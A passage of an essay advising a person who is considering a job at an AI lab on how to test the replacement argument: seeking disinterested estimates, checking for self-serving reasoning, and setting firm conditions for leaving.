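She can also borrow a method from the experiments by asking a friend with nothing to gain how likely the lab is to fill the post and how the replacement would behave. She could give the friend the facts about the post without saying which answer she hopes for. If her own estimates favour accepting much more than her friend's do, she should find out why before she signs. It helps to write down her own estimates before she knows the salary.

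She should ask whether she would accept the same reasoning from someone else. If an arms dealer or a tobacco executive told her that someone less scrupulous would otherwise have the job, she would probably want to know who that was and what the dealer or executive had done differently. She should be able to answer the same questions about herself. She should also account for replacement in the same way when she judges a job she doesn't want.

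Finally, she should decide before she starts what would make her leave. Somebody less worried could always take over from her, so she could use the replacement argument to justify staying through almost anything. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in concealing Enron's losses, said that if he had ever objected, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

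Her conditions should be hard to reinterpret later. She might resolve to leave if the lab releases a model that failed its own safety test, if her manager moves her from safety work to capabilities work, or if after 18 months she can't name one decision that went differently because she was there. She should give someone outside the lab the list and a date to ask her about it.
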